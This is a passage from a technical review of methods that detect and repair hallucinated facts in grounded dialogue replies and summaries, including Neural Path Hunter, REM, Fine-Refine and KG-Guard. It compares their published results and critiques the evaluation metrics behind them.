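| AdapterBot | 23.11 | 27.21 | 4.10 |
| GPT2-KE | 19.54 | 26.21 | 6.67 |

The least faithful system gained the most, at 6.67. This gain is attributed to AdapterBot in the paper's text but listed under GPT2-KE in its results table. The critic also flagged fewer hallucinations after repair, but this isn't independent evidence because the critic had selected which names to replace.

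The human study is more informative. In a sample of 200 GPT-2 replies that the critic had flagged, annotators found a hallucination in 97.5% before repair and 56.5% after it. The fluency score fell from 92.5 to 88.5, presumably because some of the new names didn't fit the sentence.

Repair fixed about four in ten of the hallucinated replies, and over half of the flagged replies were still hallucinated afterwards. Only about 5 of the 200 replies were faithful to begin with, so there were few that repair could have made unfaithful. A detector with a precision of 25% would send three faithful replies to repair for every unfaithful one, and this study doesn't show what would happen to them.

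Neural Path Hunter's design explains many of its failures. It can exchange one name for another, but it can't change a verb or a description, so it can't correct an error like "It's a suspension bridge". It also can't delete anything. If the reply says that Fowler and Baker also designed Tower Bridge, the claim should be dropped, but Neural Path Hunter can only put in another name from the graph. The result, "they also designed the Forth Bridge", is supported but pointless. The retriever can also choose the wrong name, which leaves a false statement containing a name from the graph and so turns an extrinsic hallucination into an intrinsic one.

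### Another team's test

In *RHO (ρ)*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested Neural Path Hunter on the same dataset, OpenDialKG. They applied it to GPT-2 and BART, a language model that reads the whole input with an encoder and writes the output with a decoder. They also built RHO, a version of BART that tries to prevent hallucinations instead of repairing them. RHO combines the vectors for the words in the conversation with vectors for the matching names and relations in the graph. It generates several replies and picks the one that best follows a path through the graph.

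| System | FeQA | Faithful replies, as judged by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 39.60 | Not reported |
| GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter | 40.83 | 72.67 |
| BART | 39.00 | Not reported |
| BART with Neural Path Hunter | 42.41 | 75.00 |
| RHO | 47.99 | 81.67 |

The improvement for GPT-2 is about half what Dziri and colleagues found (1.23 points compared with 2.44). The two papers' FeQA scores for unrepaired GPT-2 also differ by 13 points, so scores are comparable only within a paper.

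Neural Path Hunter removed some unsupported names from GPT-2's replies, raising the share of names that appeared in the graph or the conversation from 91.6% to 95.6%. For BART, that share fell slightly, from 97.0% to 96.4%. This is only one result, but it's what one would expect when a repair method has few errors to fix and makes some of its own.

RHO leads repaired BART by 6.67 points in the human ratings. It keeps nearly all of that lead without the final selection among candidates (80.67% of replies were faithful), so most of the benefit seems to come from giving the model better access to the graph while it generates a reply. However, RHO requires training a new dialogue system, whereas Neural Path Hunter works on the output of an existing one.

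In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the repair failed. The user asked what else they might know the actress Judy Davis from, and the graph linked her to the film *The Ref*. GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter replied that she starred in *The Referendum* and *The Golden Compass*, neither of which is in the supplied facts. The retriever can only insert names from the graph, so the critic probably missed both titles. In the human ratings of repaired GPT-2, extrinsic hallucinations like these were still about twice as common as intrinsic ones (18.0% versus 8.7% of replies).

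### How REM rewrites a reply

REM, which Jang and colleagues presented in December 2023, works with ordinary text instead of a graph. It rewrites replies whose DAE score is below a threshold. The rewriter is a fine-tuned BART, with 140 million parameters in the base version and 406 million in the large one. It takes the source knowledge $k$ and the draft reply $\hat{u}$ and generates a new reply $\tilde{u}$.

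Jang and colleagues divide the work between two parts:

$$p_\psi(\tilde{u}\mid k,\hat{u})\ \propto\ p_\psi(e\mid k,\hat{u})\;p_\psi(\tilde{u}\mid e,k,\hat{u})$$

Here $e$ stands for the named entities in the source, and $\psi$ for REM's parameters. The first factor, the entity miner, is a small classifier on top of BART's encoder. It labels each source token as part of a location, a person, an organization, a miscellaneous name, or no name. An off-the-shelf tagging program supplied the training labels. The second factor, the utterance generator, is BART's decoder, which generates the new reply one token at a time.

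The miner doesn't hand the generator a list of names. The two parts share an encoder, and the idea is that an encoder trained to recognize names will represent them in a way that helps the decoder use them. The training loss therefore combines both tasks. In standard notation it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REM}}=-\frac{\lambda_1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\log p(l_i\mid k,\hat{u})\;-\;\frac{\lambda_2}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\log p(u_i\mid u_{<i},k,\hat{u};e)$$

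where $l_i$ is the correct label for token $i$ of the source, $u$ is the reply a person wrote at that point in the conversation, and $N_k$ and $N_u$ are the lengths of the source and that reply. Generation always had the larger weight. The ratio $\lambda_1:\lambda_2$ was 0.7 to 1 for one dataset, 0.5 to 1 for another and 0.3 to 1 for the third.

Each training example pairs a draft from a fine-tuned BART with the human reply from the dataset, so nobody has to correct any drafts. This has two drawbacks. First, the human reply may say something entirely different from the draft, so REM learns to write a new reply in the style of the dataset instead of correcting the draft. If the people in the dataset hallucinated, REM learns that too. Second, REM has few examples in which the right response is to leave the draft alone, so it depends on the DAE filter to keep good replies from being sent to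 it.

Oddly, the formula also omits the dialogue history. A rewriter given only the source and the draft has to infer the user's question from the draft, and a bad draft may reveal little about it.

### Entity coverage

One of REM's main measures is entity coverage. Let $E_k$, $E_u$ and $E_p$ be the sets of names in the source, in the human reply and in the system's reply. Then

$$\text{EC}=\frac{|E_k\cap E_u\cap E_p|}{|E_k\cap E_u|}$$

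The score is the percentage of names the person took from the source that the system also used. If the person wrote "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it", and both names are in the passage, the system's reply "John Fowler designed it" scores 50%. "John Fowler and Thomas Telford designed it" also scores 50%, even though the system made up Telford's involvement.

Entity coverage is a form of recall. It counts correct names but doesn't penalize wrong ones, so higher coverage doesn't by itself mean less hallucination. It also ignores dates and other numbers, since the tagger only detects names. A faithful reply can score zero if it uses different facts from the passage than the person's reply did.

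### Results at a threshold of 0.5

Jang and colleagues tested REM on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and FoCus. FoCus is a set of conversations about landmarks in which the system tailors its facts to the user's stated interests. In the first three rows below, the base version of REM repairs drafts from a fine-tuned BART. In the last three, the large version repairs drafts from published dialogue systems. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the human reply, and Distinct-2 is the share of word pairs that aren't repeats. Each cell gives the score before and after repair.

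| Dataset and source of drafts | Entity coverage (%) | DAE | ROUGE-L | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoCus, BART | 7.54 → 23.40 | 0.60 → 0.83 | 28.04 → 33.14 | 0.80 → 0.73 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, BART | 14.23 → 14.57 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 34.02 → 34.17 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
| CMU-DoG, BART | 3.40 → 4.95 | 0.26 → 0.40 | 13.14 → 11.92 | 0.83 → 0.70 |
| FoCus, INFO | 0.05 → 0.11 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 54.27 → 52.30 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
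| Wizard of Wikipedia, EDMem | 0.00 → 4.51 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 15.21 → 18.30 | 0.71 → 0.68 |
| CMU-DoG, ITDD | 0.00 → 1.01 | 0.12 → 0.30 | 9.39 → 10.44 | 0.82 → 0.67 |

DAE and entity coverage rise in every row, but by very different amounts. With BART's drafts, the increase is large on FoCus and tiny on Wizard of Wikipedia, where the average DAE score was already 0.84 and few replies probably needed a rewrite. INFO's entity coverage of 0.05% seems implausibly low for a system whose replies overlap so much with the human ones. The source passages printed with INFO's replies are in lower case, which may have caused the tagger to miss entities.

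DAE scores would rise somewhat even if the rewrites were no better than the drafts. DAE makes random errors, and a reply selected for its low score is more likely than average to have been scored too low. Its replacement gets a fresh score, which will tend to be higher. This could explain much of an increase as small as 0.03, but not the increase on FoCus.

A bigger concern is the quality of the drafts. Several of the BART drafts that Jang and colleagues print from FoCus are barely English, such as "National for Per Arts in opened 2007" and "was from 35 18 to 39". Drafts from Wizard of Wikipedia tend to stop mid-sentence, as if they had hit a length limit. REM turned the "National for Per Arts" draft into a fluent reply that the National Center for the Performing Arts opened in 2007 and is Asia's largest theatre complex. This is an improvement, but much of it comes from fixing broken text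 that a current language model would rarely produce.

Another experiment supports this reading. Jang and colleagues used ChatGPT to introduce factual errors into the human replies, then had REM rewrite them all. On FoCus, the altered replies had an average DAE score of 0.63 and an entity coverage of 27.8% before repair, both better than the figures for BART's ordinary drafts. The base version of REM raised them to 0.85 and 46.7%. On Wizard of Wikipedia, DAE rose from 0.32 to 0.75. REM can clearly fix planted errors in fluent text, although every reply in this test needed repair.

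REM also repaired replies that ChatGPT had written from scratch, again with a threshold of 0.5. On FoCus, entity coverage rose by 3.3 points, from 42.7% to 46.1%, compared with 15.9 points for BART's drafts. On Wizard of Wikipedia, entity coverage rose from 6.9% to 16.0%, and DAE rose from 0.36 to 0.77. ChatGPT may have relied less on the supplied passage on Wizard of Wikipedia, which would leave more for REM to change.

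### Less variety, and some new inventions

Distinct-2 falls in every row of the results. Jang and colleagues think REM causes this by removing hallucinated words that had made the drafts more varied. That is plausible, but length could also explain the drop, because they set a minimum of 32 tokens for each rewrite and longer texts repeat more words. On CMU-DoG, where the drafts are often very short, the share of distinct single words drops from 0.40 to 0.25.

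The minimum length may also encourage padding. In a FoCus conversation about Elizabeth Bay House in Sydney, REM gave the correct dates and builder and then added, "I got this information on the internet." In CMU-DoG, one draft about the film *Mean Girls* only asked what the user thought of it. REM's version begins "I really liked it" and praises Lindsay Lohan's acting, a personal opinion that BEGIN's annotators would have had to mark as unsupported. People in CMU-DoG often talk like this, so REM learned to do it from its training data.

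In other cases, REM adds supported facts but leaves an unsupported claim in place. In one draft from Wizard of Wikipedia, the speaker claims to have been to Qatar a few times and says it's a busy place. The rewrite drops the visits, keeps "pretty busy place", and adds a sentence from the passage about Stone Age tools. DAE averages over all the grammatical links in a reply, so the new reply should score better than the old one even though one unsupported claim remains.

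### The human comparison

For each dataset, Jang and colleagues asked people to compare 100 below-threshold drafts with REM's versions. The judges chose the better reply for fluency, faithfulness to the source, and how well it paraphrased the source instead of copying it. REM's versions won in most cases on all three datasets. They never lost on FoCus and did worst on CMU-DoG.

The result is less impressive given that some of the drafts were as garbled as "was from 35 18 to 39". The judgment is also relative. A rewrite with one hallucination beats a draft with three, so these wins don't measure the share of replies that were faithful after repair. The study of Neural Path Hunter measured that share, which is where its 56.5% figure comes from, but REM has no equivalent figure. The comparison also leaves out most of the good replies that a rewrite might spoil, because all the drafts had low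 scores.

### What the entity miner adds

To test whether the entity miner helps, Jang and colleagues trained REM with and without it and compared the results on FoCus. The column headings in the paper's table appear to be in the wrong places, because the unrepaired BART row has the same five numbers as in the main results but under different measures. The version below uses what must be the right order.

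| Version | Entity coverage (%) | DAE | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.54 | 0.60 | 28.04 |
| REM base, without the miner | 23.28 | 0.82 | 33.08 |
| REM base, with the miner | 23.40 | 0.83 | 33.14 |
| REM large, without the miner | 24.17 | 0.82 | 34.44 |
| REM large, with the miner | 20.58 | 0.84 | 34.56 |

In the base version, the miner adds only 0.12 points of entity coverage. In the large version, it lowers entity coverage by 3.6 points, though the score of 20.58 behind that drop may be a copying error, since the same number appears in the neighboring column. The paper describes this exception as a fall in DAE, as the misplaced headings would suggest. Either way, almost all of REM's improvement comes from training a model to rewrite drafts using the source, not from the miner that gave the method its name.

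### Training on one dataset and repairing another

Jang and colleagues also trained the large version of REM on each dataset and tested it on all three, this time rewriting every reply.

| Tested on | Trained on | Entity coverage (%) | DAE | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoCus | FoCus | 50.64 | 0.84 | 46.55 |
| FoCus | Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.03 | 0.03 | 8.65 |
| FoCus | CMU-DoG | 17.02 | 0.29 | 15.72 |
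| Wizard of Wikipedia | Wizard of Wikipedia | 20.84 | 0.77 | 31.55 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | FoCus | 21.21 | 0.78 | 30.12 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | 18.99 | 0.74 | 29.16 |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 6.90 | 0.43 | 12.44 |
| CMU-DoG | FoCus | 12.51 | 0.83 | 7.08 |
| CMU-DoG | Wizard of Wikipedia | 3.40 | 0.26 | 13.14 |

The last row should be ignored. All its numbers are identical to those for BART's unrepaired drafts, so it's probably a copying mistake.

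REM trained on FoCus does well on every dataset. On CMU-DoG, its DAE score is nearly twice that of the version trained on CMU-DoG. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The human replies in FoCus all draw on the source, while most of those in Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU-DoG contain hallucinations. The lower ROUGE-L score on CMU-DoG fits this explanation, because a more faithful reply will look less like the chatty human ones.

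In the Wizard of Wikipedia rows, the version trained on CMU-DoG gets 0.74 against 0.78, a much smaller gap than we would expect if faithful training data were decisive. The drop from 0.84 to 0.03 on FoCus also looks too large to come from a difference in faithfulness alone. FoCus drafts are distinctively garbled, and a rewriter that wasn't trained on such drafts may be unable to repair them. Faithful training data probably helps, but these tests don't separate its effect from that of familiar drafts.

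### Training an editor on corrections

Some work on summaries avoids both drawbacks of REM's training pairs by using text that people corrected by hand, as *FaithDial* does. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) describes an editing model trained on summaries that people have checked. The target is the human correction if the summary has an error and the original summary if it has none, so the model is trained directly to leave correct summaries unchanged.

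In *GenAudit*, Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained editing models on Wikipedia summaries that annotators had corrected with as few changes as possible. On new examples from the same dataset, one of their best models changed 76% of the wrong words, and 87% of the words it changed were wrong. GPT-4, with four examples in its prompt, changed 38% of the wrong words, and 64% of the words it changed were wrong. The fine-tuned model had the advantage of training on examples from this dataset, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

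They then had the editor check summaries that eight language models had written of news articles, Reddit posts and conversations between doctors and patients. About 4% of the words were wrong. Of the words the editor flagged, 95% were real errors, which is encouraging when errors are so rare, but in exchange it found only 40% of the wrong words. Deciding what to write instead was harder, and people accepted 78% of the suggested replacements. The summaries did not include dialogue replies, where opinions and small talk would make the editor's job harder.

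### What each design can fix

| | Neural Path Hunter | REM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | Can replace it, if the right name is in the nearby graph | Can replace it, if the passage has the right name |
| Wrong description or verb | Can't change it | Can change it |
| Extra claim with no support | Can't delete it | Can delete it, but may keep it or add others |
| Garbled or unfinished draft | Can't mend it | Can mend it |
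| Correct words elsewhere in the reply | Leaves them alone, unless the critic flags them | May change or drop them |
| What it needs | A knowledge graph and a critic that labels words | A correct passage, a score for the whole reply, and faithful human replies to learn from |

REM can fix far more kinds of error than Neural Path Hunter, but it can also do more damage. It can add new content to a response, such as praise for an actress. Neural Path Hunter can't do this, though it can put the wrong name in a sentence.

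Neural Path Hunter needs a knowledge graph, so it can't be used with most current assistants, which answer from retrieved documents. However, the quality of its training data matters less than it does for REM. Many of the human replies in OpenDialKG mention unsupported names, but Neural Path Hunter's retriever won't repeat them because it can only choose names from the graph, a restriction that REM doesn't have.

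Both methods also rely on having the right source. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that REM depends on the search that supplies the passage. If the search returns a passage about the Forth Road Bridge, which opened in 1964, REM may well replace the correct date, 1890, with 1964, and the response would score higher on every faithfulness measure.

Graph-based repair has since moved away from specially trained retrievers. *Position* (2026) describes newer systems that extract the claims from a draft, check them against a knowledge graph, and prompt a language model to revise the draft. The model can delete a claim or rephrase a sentence, as REM can, and it needs no training pairs.

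## Repair by prompting a language model

A developer who prompts a large model to revise drafts needs no training pairs, and the same model can write the draft, check it and revise it. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out the usual process as three functions. In the notation used so far, they are

$$\hat{u}=\mathcal{M}(x),\qquad f=\mathcal{C}(x,\hat{u}),\qquad \tilde{u}=\mathcal{R}(x,\hat{u},f)$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as the conversation and any source passages. The model $\mathcal{M}$ writes a draft $\hat{u}$, the critic $\mathcal{C}$ produces feedback $f$, and the reviser $\mathcal{R}$ writes a new reply $\tilde{u}$. The feedback can be a score, a label or a written comment. If the new reply still has faults, the system can send it back to the critic and repeat the process.

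### Where the feedback comes from

A critic can't add much if it has only the information the model had when it wrote the draft. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about second passes in general and cites tests in which another attempt without outside feedback kept old errors or introduced new ones. New information can come from a retrieved passage, a separately trained detector, a tool or the user.

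In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much user feedback helps models improve answers. They planted errors, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition, in answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions. They then had two models try to improve the answers with and without simulated user feedback, and repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

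| Reviser | Planted errors fixed without feedback | Planted errors fixed with feedback | Real complaints resolved without feedback | Real complaints resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

The figures for real complaints are rough, because the model that judged whether a revision had resolved a complaint agreed only weakly with human annotators. Gemini fixed most planted errors without help, presumably because they contradicted facts it had learned in training. An invented detail about a company's refund policy would be harder to detect, so outside feedback probably helps more in grounded dialogue than it did in these tests.

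Good feedback helps only if the model can act on it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool to check the links they had cited. In GPT-5.1's final answers, 0.6% of the links were dead. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, had the same tool but ended with 7.5% because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

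### How Fine-Refine works

Chen, Gan and Purver (2026), in *Fine-Refine*, apply the loop to dialogue, with feedback on each atomic claim. Each round has five steps:

1. Splitting: a language model splits the reply into atomic claims. Its prompt includes two worked examples, which a keyword search picks for their similarity to the reply.
2. Retrieval: a search over Wikipedia returns four passages for each claim. The query contains the conversation as well as the claim.
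3. Verification: the model reads the passages and the conversation, reasons step by step, and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
4. Fluency: GPT-2 computes the perplexity of each claim, which is a measure of how unexpected its wording is.
5. Revision: the model receives the conversation, the reply, and the list of claims with their labels and fluency scores. It then writes a new reply.

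The new reply goes through the same steps, for three rounds in total. One model does the splitting, verification and revision. There is no threshold, so the system revises every reply three times, even if all its claims pass the first check.

If $q_i$ is the perplexity of claim $i$, its fluency score is

$$e_i=1-\frac{q_i-\min(q)}{\max(q)-\min(q)+\epsilon}$$

where the minimum and maximum are over the claims in that reply, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The most fluent claim gets 1 and the least fluent gets about 0. This is an odd measure of fluency. One claim always gets close to 0, however well written it is, unless all the perplexities are equal. The score also applies to the wording of the claims on the list, such as "Speaker B says there are 36 signs in the decan", and nobody will ever read those sentences in the reply.

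A bigger limitation of the revision step is that, according to the paper's formulas, the reviser receives the labels but not the retrieved passages. If the draft says the Forth Bridge opened in 1980, the labels indicate that this is wrong but don't give the correct year, 1890. The reviser has to supply the year from its training, guess it or drop the claim.

### Measuring the result

Chen and colleagues evaluate replies with two numbers. Let $S$, $R$ and $N$ be the numbers of claims that are supported, refuted and lacking enough information. Then

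$$\text{dialogue fact score}=\frac{S}{S+R},\qquad \text{unverifiable share}=\frac{N}{S+R+N}$$

For example, the reply "It's a suspension bridge that opened in 1890, and it looks best at sunset" has one refuted claim, one supported claim and one that nobody can check. Its fact score is therefore 50%, and its unverifiable share is 33%. The fact score excludes the sunset remark. It would also exclude an invented detail that Wikipedia doesn't cover, although most work on grounded dialogue would count that as a hallucination.

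Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,111 turns from HybriDialogue, a set of conversations about Wikipedia text and tables, and 1,973 from OpenDialKG. They compared Fine-Refine with Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model comments on qualities of its own output, such as coherence and fluency, and then revises it. The original Self-Refine doesn't check facts, so they gave it the same verifier and retrieved passages as Fine-Refine. Both methods ran for three rounds.

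| Dataset and model | Fact score: draft | Fact score: Self-Refine | Fact score: Fine-Refine | Unverifiable (%): draft | Unverifiable (%): Self-Refine | Unverifiable (%): Fine-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybriDialogue, Mistral 7B | 77.41 | 79.65 | 80.62 | 50.28 | 63.10 | 45.97 |
| HybriDialogue, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.74 | 81.73 | 85.89 | 50.56 | 61.18 | 41.62 |
| HybriDialogue, Qwen3-8B | 73.22 | 75.66 | 80.85 | 54.26 | 61.99 | 48.37 |
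| OpenDialKG, Mistral 7B | 86.79 | 77.12 | 86.81 | 49.60 | 59.20 | 46.52 |
| OpenDialKG, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.00 | 88.83 | 88.84 | 46.27 | 48.91 | 36.51 |
| OpenDialKG, Qwen3-8B | 84.16 | 85.14 | 87.91 | 59.36 | 60.65 | 56.99 |

Fine-Refine's largest gain in fact score is 7.63 points, for Qwen on HybriDialogue. The smallest is 0.02 points, for Mistral on OpenDialKG, where Self-Refine lowered the score by almost 10 points despite having the same evidence.

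The share of *all* claims that are supported is the fact score times one minus the unverifiable share. For Qwen on HybriDialogue, Fine-Refine raised this share from about 33% to 42%, so more than half of the claims were still unsupported. Self-Refine lowered it in all six rows, though it raised the fact score in five of them. General advice to improve a reply may encourage a model to add material, much of which is hard to check.

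These numbers measure whether the evidence a search finds in Wikipedia supports a reply's claims, which is slightly different from faithfulness. The drafts seem to come from the models' own memory, and a claim can lack support because the search failed. The evaluation uses the same three labels as the feedback, and any mistake common to the two checks would make the repair look better than it is. People didn't rate the repaired replies.

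### Naturalness, rounds and cost

Fine-Refine made replies less natural in every reported case, as judged by Gemma 3 27B on a scale from 1 to 3. The paper's example is Mistral on HybriDialogue, whose naturalness score fell from 2.948 to 2.775, or 5.9%. Mistral's score fell further on OpenDialKG, from 2.914 to 2.627, where three rounds of revision barely improved factual accuracy.

One published example shows that a small correction can make a reply worse. In a conversation about the decans, 36 groups of stars in ancient Egyptian astronomy, the user asks how many signs there are. Qwen replies that there are 36 signs in the decan, each representing a group of stars. The verifier rejects the claim about 36 signs, and the revision reads, "There are 36 decans, each representing a group of stars." The fact score rises from 0.5 to 1, but the rating for fitting the conversation falls from 2.99 to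 2.04, perhaps because the reply no longer uses the user's word, "signs". The draft used "decan" slightly wrongly, but most users would have learned the same thing from either version.

Most of the benefit comes from the first round. On HybriDialogue, Qwen's fact score rose from 73.22 to 79.39 after the first round, then to 80.74 after the second and 80.85 after the third. On OpenDialKG, the first round accounted for 3.20 of the 3.75 points gained.

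The average reply contains 8.22 claims, each of which needs a search and a verification. With the splitting and revision steps, each round takes about 10 calls to the language model, so three rounds take about 31 if the number of claims stays the same. Stopping after one round would cut the calls by two-thirds and keep over 80% of Qwen's improvement.

The factual labels on individual claims account for nearly all the benefit of the feedback. After one round on HybriDialogue, Qwen scored 79.42 with these labels alone, 79.39 with labels and fluency scores, and 74.34 with fluency scores alone. Feedback on the whole reply, without splitting it into claims, gave 74.36. Splitting helped the other two models less, raising Mistral's score by 1.1 points and Llama's by 1.9.

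### Sending back only what a detector flags

Fine-Refine uses one model to find and fix errors. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the correction of document summaries into three steps: detect, critique and refine.

1. Detect: MiniCheck, a small trained classifier, compares each sentence with the document. If every sentence passes, the summary stays as it is.
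2. Critique: for each failed sentence, a language model quotes the faulty words, explains what is wrong with them and suggests a correction.
3. Refine: a language model receives all the comments together and makes the smallest edits that deal with them.

The separate detector greatly helped weak critics. Without it, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B reported no error in 99% of the sentences where people had found one. When MiniCheck selected the sentences, the model's comments matched the human explanation 58% of the time. The detector made GPT-4's results worse. GPT-4's comments matched 76% of the human explanations without MiniCheck and 61% with it, because errors that the detector misses never reach the critic.

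Telling the reviser how to fix an error also helped. GPT-4 scored summaries from 1 to 5 before and after revision. On one dataset, the average score rose by 0.39 when the reviser received the full comments and by 0.19 when the comments only marked the faulty words. This suggests that Fine-Refine might do better if it passed on the evidence as well as the labels.

Even when detection is good, a weak model can revise badly. Llama 2 7B, without fine-tuning, wrote comments on the sentences that MiniCheck flagged and then revised the summaries. On a set of longer summaries, GPT-4 rated 2% of the revisions as better than the original and 32% as worse. Llama 2 7B is very old now, but small models remain popular for this kind of job because they're cheap.

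*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) flags individual names in a model's answers to questions about a knowledge graph and prompts the model to answer again. The model answers a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" by choosing one or more names from a relevant part of the graph. A small detector, trained on labeled answers from the same system, checks each name. Its input includes the links between the name, its neighbors and the things mentioned in the question. If the detector flags nothing, the answer stands. Otherwise, the model gets the question, the graph and its last answer again, with a list of the flagged names, and can try up to five times.

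| Dataset | F1 before | F1 after | Exactly right before (%) | Exactly right after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 59.5 | 72.5 | 42.8 | 60.4 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 57.2 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 68.8 |
| PUGG (in Polish) | 53.1 | 67.2 | 45.3 | 62.3 |

These gains are much bigger than Fine-Refine's, but the conditions were favorable. Between about half and 72% of the names in the first answers were wrong, so most flags would have been correct. A list of allowed names also makes revision much easier than in conversation, because ruling out one wrong name leaves fewer to choose from.

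As with Fine-Refine, most of the improvement came in the first round. In a substantial share of cases, the detector still flagged something after the fifth round. Sawczyn and colleagues point out that the loop can't recover a correct answer that the search left out of the graph. More rounds wouldn't help in such cases, and the system would need a new search.

### Asking the model to list names first

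Another option is to improve the prompt, which requires no training. Jang and colleagues also tried their method, REM, as a prompt for ChatGPT. A plain prompt asked ChatGPT to return the reply unchanged if it agreed with the source, and otherwise to rewrite it. The REM prompt also told ChatGPT to list the names it needed from the source before rewriting the reply. The table gives the average DAE faithfulness scores at a threshold of 0.5. The trained version of REM is the base model for BART's drafts and the large model for ChatGPT's.

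| Dataset and source of drafts | Draft | Plain prompt | REM prompt | Trained REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoCus, BART | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, BART | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CMU-DoG, BART | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| FoCus, ChatGPT | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| CMU-DoG, ChatGPT | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

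The list of names helped in every row, and by a lot in three of them. In the trained version, by contrast, the entity miner added almost nothing. A likely explanation is that the prompt makes ChatGPT write the names down, so it can refer to them as it writes the reply, whereas the trained miner never gives its generator a list.

Replies with more names aren't always better, though. On CMU-DoG, where people mostly chat about films, word overlap with the human reply fell from 13.44 for ChatGPT's drafts to 10.04 after the REM prompt. The printed prompts include an instruction to consider the user's question but no slot for the question itself, so ChatGPT may have revised the replies without seeing it.

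### Results with stronger models

All the dialogue results above come from small or old models. The best evidence from stronger ones concerns short factual questions. *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions with one indisputable answer each. Both models could already search the web before answering.

The method searches again, with the draft answer in the query. In one example, the question is who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the draft answer is Collin Roesler. A search that includes Roesler's name finds a list of winners, which gives Annick Bricaud for 2018. The model must then choose to keep or revise its answer and quote a piece of evidence. A simple program rejects a revision and keeps the draft if the revision has no evidence, has the wrong form (such as a date question answered without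 a date), or shares too little wording with the quoted text.

The share of correct answers rose from 63.7% to 67.7% for Claude and from 67.3% to 73.1% for GPT-5. Claude's version changed only 5.6% of the answers, or about 240. It corrected 180 answers, only about 11% of the incorrect drafts, and made 8 correct drafts wrong, about 0.3% of the correct ones.

It isn't clear which part of the design accounts for the results. On 300 questions from another dataset, several variants performed about as well as the full method, including one that just asked the model to reconsider. A dialogue reply with eight claims and a friendly question at the end is also much harder for a simple program to check than a name or a year. Still, the results show that a strong model can revise its answers while rarely making a good one worse, at least if the rules favor keeping the draft.

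### Choosing among several replies

Instead of editing a reply, a system can generate several and pick the best. *PICK* (Wilie, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did this for Wizard of Wikipedia. GPT-2 or T5 generated up to ten candidates. The system scored each one on its word overlap with the source and on how well it suited the conversation, as estimated by a dialogue model, then chose the candidate with the highest sum of the two scores.

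In one conversation, the user says they heard that the singer Axl Rose was known for throwing tantrums. GPT-2's default reply was "He was known for throwing tantrums". PICK chose a candidate saying that various media outlets had named Rose one of the greatest singers of all time, which the source supports. (It does ignore the tantrums.)

Crowdworkers rated 100 replies from each system on a scale from 1 to 4.

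| Replies | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, default choice | 2.26 | 1.48 |
| GPT-2, PICK's choice | 2.49 | 1.86 |
| T5, default choice | 2.51 | 1.87 |
| T5, PICK's choice | 2.56 | 2.01 |
| Human-written | 2.64 | 2.09 |

All the improvements are statistically significant except T5's gain in faithfulness. Unlike Fine-Refine, PICK made the replies fit the conversation better, probably because it scored relevance directly. Its weakness is that its word-overlap score favors copied text. Wilie and colleagues found cases where PICK chose a poor reply because the reply repeated so much of the source.

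Bondarenko and colleagues used the same idea to win the generation task of SemEval-2026 Task 8, the competition based on MTRAG-UN, against 25 other teams. They had seven different models answer each question. GPT-4o-mini then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the passages, and the system returned the highest-scoring answer. The system's overall score, which combines faithfulness with answer quality and similarity to a reference answer, was 0.783, compared with 0.748 for the best single model among the seven and 0.639 for the organizers' best baseline.

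On answerable questions, the judge's choices scored 0.785 and random choices from the same seven answers scored 0.760. The best single model, GLM-4.6 with worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.782, so adding six models and a judge gained 0.003. On questions too vague to answer, the ensemble scored slightly lower than GLM-4.6 (0.367 against 0.381) because the judge sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for details.

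The scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, are also slightly high. It gave the chosen answers an average of 0.98 for faithfulness, while the organizers' judges gave them 0.93. Choosing the highest-scoring of seven answers tends to select those that the judge has overrated.

A judge selecting among repairs may also fail to recognize a good one. In Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions in which only one had fixed the planted error. It chose the right one 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without feedback, but 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. The judge had no source passage, which would presumably help. But a judge from the same model family as the writer may well miss the same errors.

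Selection can't damage a good reply by editing it or create a clumsy join between old and new text. But it fails if every candidate has a fault, which is likely when the source doesn't contain the answer.

### Saying that the source doesn't have the answer

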